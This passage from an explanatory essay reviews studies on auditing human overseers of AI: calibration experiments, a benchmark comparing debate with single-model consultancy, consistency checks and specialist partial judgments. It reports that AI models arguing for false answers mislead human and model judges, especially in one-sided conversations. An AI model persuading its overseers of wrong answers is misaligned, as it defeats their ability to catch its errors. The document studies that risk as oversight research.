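The figures for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task who scored too high unaided (84% and 89%) to count as a non-specialist. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which is impossible for questions that never resolve. Even with this feedback, participants were overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined answers implied 99% confidence, but only 81% of those answers were right.

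The improvement may not show that people could spot the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the exam data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that participants were right less often after longer conversations with the model. They suggest that participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

A rough calculation supports this. People who score 57% on four-option questions, guessing whenever they don't know, must know about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answers to all the other questions, and those were right 57% of the time (the model's accuracy when simply asked), they would score 76%. They actually scored 75%. This strategy will help less as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

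### Judging an AI system that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The AI system was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and discussed them with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

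That answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions. Seventy-two of the 192 people got that question right, a specificity of 38%. The overall accuracy implies a sensitivity of about 82%. The 38% may overstate how well people caught the wrong answer, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

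Half of the participants had first read arguments by the model for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than the others' (73% compared with 69%), but they were significantly more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, so it needs repeating. The participants who read the arguments had worse Brier scores for their final probabilities, probably because the others deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. An audit based only on Brier scores would have favoured the people who were worse at catching errors.

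For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. They read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger model, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, but these did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This also happened among the 39 people in a later round who earned $15 for each correct answer.

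The researchers blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have tended to fail on questions where a web search is also misleading. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers.

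Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but there is a good case for having overseers reach their own answer before seeing GPT-4's. If people working alone were right 73% of the time and made mistakes independently of GPT-4, the two would agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. People who have already read GPT-4's answer cannot provide this independent check.

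Tests with withheld answers can measure sensitivity and specificity directly if the specialists are right. The results apply to other kinds of oversight only if the mistakes that fool a freelancer on a legal question resemble those that would fool an engineer on a safety argument. Neither study tested whether people who did well also judged questions accurately when the outcome came later.

### How much an oversight method favours the truth

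An overseer can score well simply by accepting everything from an accurate AI system. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore measure how much more persuasive an AI system is when it argues for the truth:

agent score difference = ln(t) − ln(f)

In the difference ln t − ln f, t is the probability that a judge gives the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and f is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI system has argued for that one. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The difference is zero for a judge who believes everything, because t and f are then both 1.

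The measure can also be applied to the quiz experiment in which Claude argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When Claude argued for the right answer, 82.4% of quiz takers accepted it, and when it argued for the wrong one, 44.9% did. Treating these shares as probabilities gives a difference of 0.61. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time, which gives a difference of 0.86. By this measure, hearing one side from Claude reduced the advantage of the truth.

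Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with the small language model GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version based on the Brier score, with a maximum of 2.

| What the judge saw | Advantage of the true answer |
|---|---|
| The question only | 1.24 |
| One argument | 1.23 |
| A conversation with one AI model | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate between two AI models | 1.37 to 1.42 |

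Debate helped modestly. The gain is roughly equivalent to the judge giving the right answer an average probability of 85% instead of 81%. Letting the judge question a single AI model made the judge much easier to mislead.

People may react differently from GPT-4o mini, so the ranking is weak evidence about human overseers. The method also requires known answers, and it assumes that a model told to defend a false answer argues in much the same way as a truly deceptive one.

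### Contradictory answers

Auditors can sometimes prove that a forecaster is wrong without knowing the outcome. If a forecaster gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is too high. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

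They used ten checks of this kind, one of which concerns conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of raising taxes if elected, the forecaster should give a 20% chance to both happening.

The researchers tested forecasters built on eight language models on questions that resolved between May and August 2024, and compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that forecasters that contradicted themselves more were less accurate.

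| | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on a general exam, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate, as the exam results suggest. The conditional check seems to add information beyond model strength, since it did well on both sets of questions. But this comparison did not include people and, like the ranking of AI models by their reasoning grades, it does not show which of a single forecaster's answers to trust.

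A forecaster can also easily be consistent without being accurate. One who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or do better on the other checks.

Auditors could adapt the idea for overseers by showing them two opposite answers to the same question, weeks apart. Suppose the overseer from the earlier examples, who approves 85% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, judges 200 such pairs. If the two verdicts in a pair are independent, the expected results are:

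| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Wrong verdicts | Visible without the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves both | 85 | 85 | Yes |
| Rejects both | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Approves only the right answer | 85 | 0 | No |
| Approves only the wrong answer | 15 | 30 | No |

The contradictions prove that at least 100 of the 400 verdicts are wrong, while the true number is 130. The check misses pairs in which the overseer consistently prefers the wrong answer, so an overseer who got every question wrong would show no contradictions.

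### Predicting another group's answer

In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters earn more the closer they come to the median forecast of another skilled group. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully should do the same and report an honest estimate, since that is the best guess at what the others will say.

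This works only if forecasters trust one another to make the effort. If everyone expects everyone else to write down zero, forecasters win the prize by writing zero too. Forecasters also have a reason to ignore good evidence that they think the other group lacks.

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 with ten questions on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, which would resolve at the end of the month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In the first, the most accurate forecasters won $100. In the second, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

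The first two groups' middle estimates were about equally accurate (p = .40), and both groups did better than the third. On full ranges of estimates, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy (p = .03). Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people to forecast carefully. But the test favoured the method, because participants were trying to match a panel with a proven record.

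In a second study, skilled groups shared an error. In the summer of 2020, two separate teams of experienced forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would reduce them. The teams ranked the policies' effects for 2020 very similarly (correlation of 0.83). But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. They predicted about 110,000 deaths for 2021, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September of that year. The 2020 figure was still within the range the forecasters considered plausible, but anyone who had correctly predicted 379,000 would probably have lost money for being so far from the other team.

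Comparing forecasters with their peers can also help identify good ones. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, 894 people made forecasts and predicted what others would forecast. Scores based on peers' forecasts measured skill more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that such scores, which are available as soon as people have made their forecasts, were valid and reliable measures of forecasting talent.

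Scoring a forecaster against peers' forecasts can be more accurate than scoring against a single outcome, because peers' forecasts depend less on luck. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 95% will usually score better on the outcome than one who says 70%. Scored against a crowd forecast of 68%, the second forecaster would immediately come out ahead. This advantage disappears if the crowd is badly wrong.

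### Specialists who can rule out an answer

Some questions are too broad for any one specialist. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

Suppose each patient has one of four kinds of illness, each with its own specialist. For every patient, the auditors choose one of the four specialists at random and ask only whether the illness is in that specialist's field. A yes settles the diagnosis, while a no rules out one of the four kinds.

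If the specialists rule out an option for 300 patients, and the AI system had chosen that very option for 30 of them, those 30 diagnoses are wrong. Since a wrong diagnosis could be any of three options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out each of them, only about a third of the wrong diagnoses come to light this way. The AI system was therefore wrong for about 90 patients and right for 70%. In general, for K options,

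accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

where q is the share of cases in which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, here 90%.

The estimate is less precise than one from full diagnoses. With 300 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and matching the precision of full diagnoses would take almost four times as many cases. The estimate also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If they wrongly ruled out six of the AI system's correct diagnoses, the estimate would fall from 70% to 64%.

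Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks. On summaries of medical papers, for example, it estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8%, compared with 70.4% using full answers. But they generated the specialists' replies from the known answers, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but don't show how reliably real specialists can rule out answers.

Auditors could apply the same method to human overseers. They could estimate the accuracy of the answers an overseer approved and of those the overseer rejected, and so work out the overseer's sensitivity and specificity even if nobody could answer the questions in full.

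### Using outcomes to test the checks

Auditors can learn which of these checks to trust by testing them on questions that will resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends a related approach for forecasting tournaments, which is to score people on accuracy where possible and, on topics that are hard to score objectively, on how well they predict one another's judgments.

For example, 40 overseers might each judge 300 AI forecasts that will resolve within a year. Before any forecast resolves, auditors would record how each overseer performs on questions with withheld answers, how often they approve contradictory forecasts, and how closely their verdicts match those of a separate group. At the end of the year, the auditors would compare these results with each overseer's sensitivity and specificity.

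*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 ways of identifying good forecasters and compares a selection of them on data from the Good Judgment Project. Past accuracy tends to correlate most strongly with skill, followed by agreement with peers. Signs of expertise, such as education and publications, tend to correlate least. If the same is true of overseers, organisations that choose them by their credentials are using one of the weaker predictors of skill.

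With 40 overseers, a study would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.43 or more. If auditors try many checks, some will appear to work by luck, so they should choose the best ones using half the questions and test them on the other half.

Auditors should also examine the mistakes that every check missed. If 1,000 approved answers passed every check and 80 later proved wrong, those 80 would show what kinds of answers overseers, their colleagues and the specialists all tend to misjudge. If most involved long technical arguments, passing every check would be little reason to trust an approved safety case that relied on such an argument. Applying the 8% error rate to questions that never resolve would require the same assumptions as applying any other measured record.

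Auditors should not tie overseers' pay to these checks while testing whether the checks predict accuracy. An overseer who earns a bonus for agreeing with colleagues may learn to guess their verdicts without getting better at judging answers, and agreement could then stop predicting accuracy.
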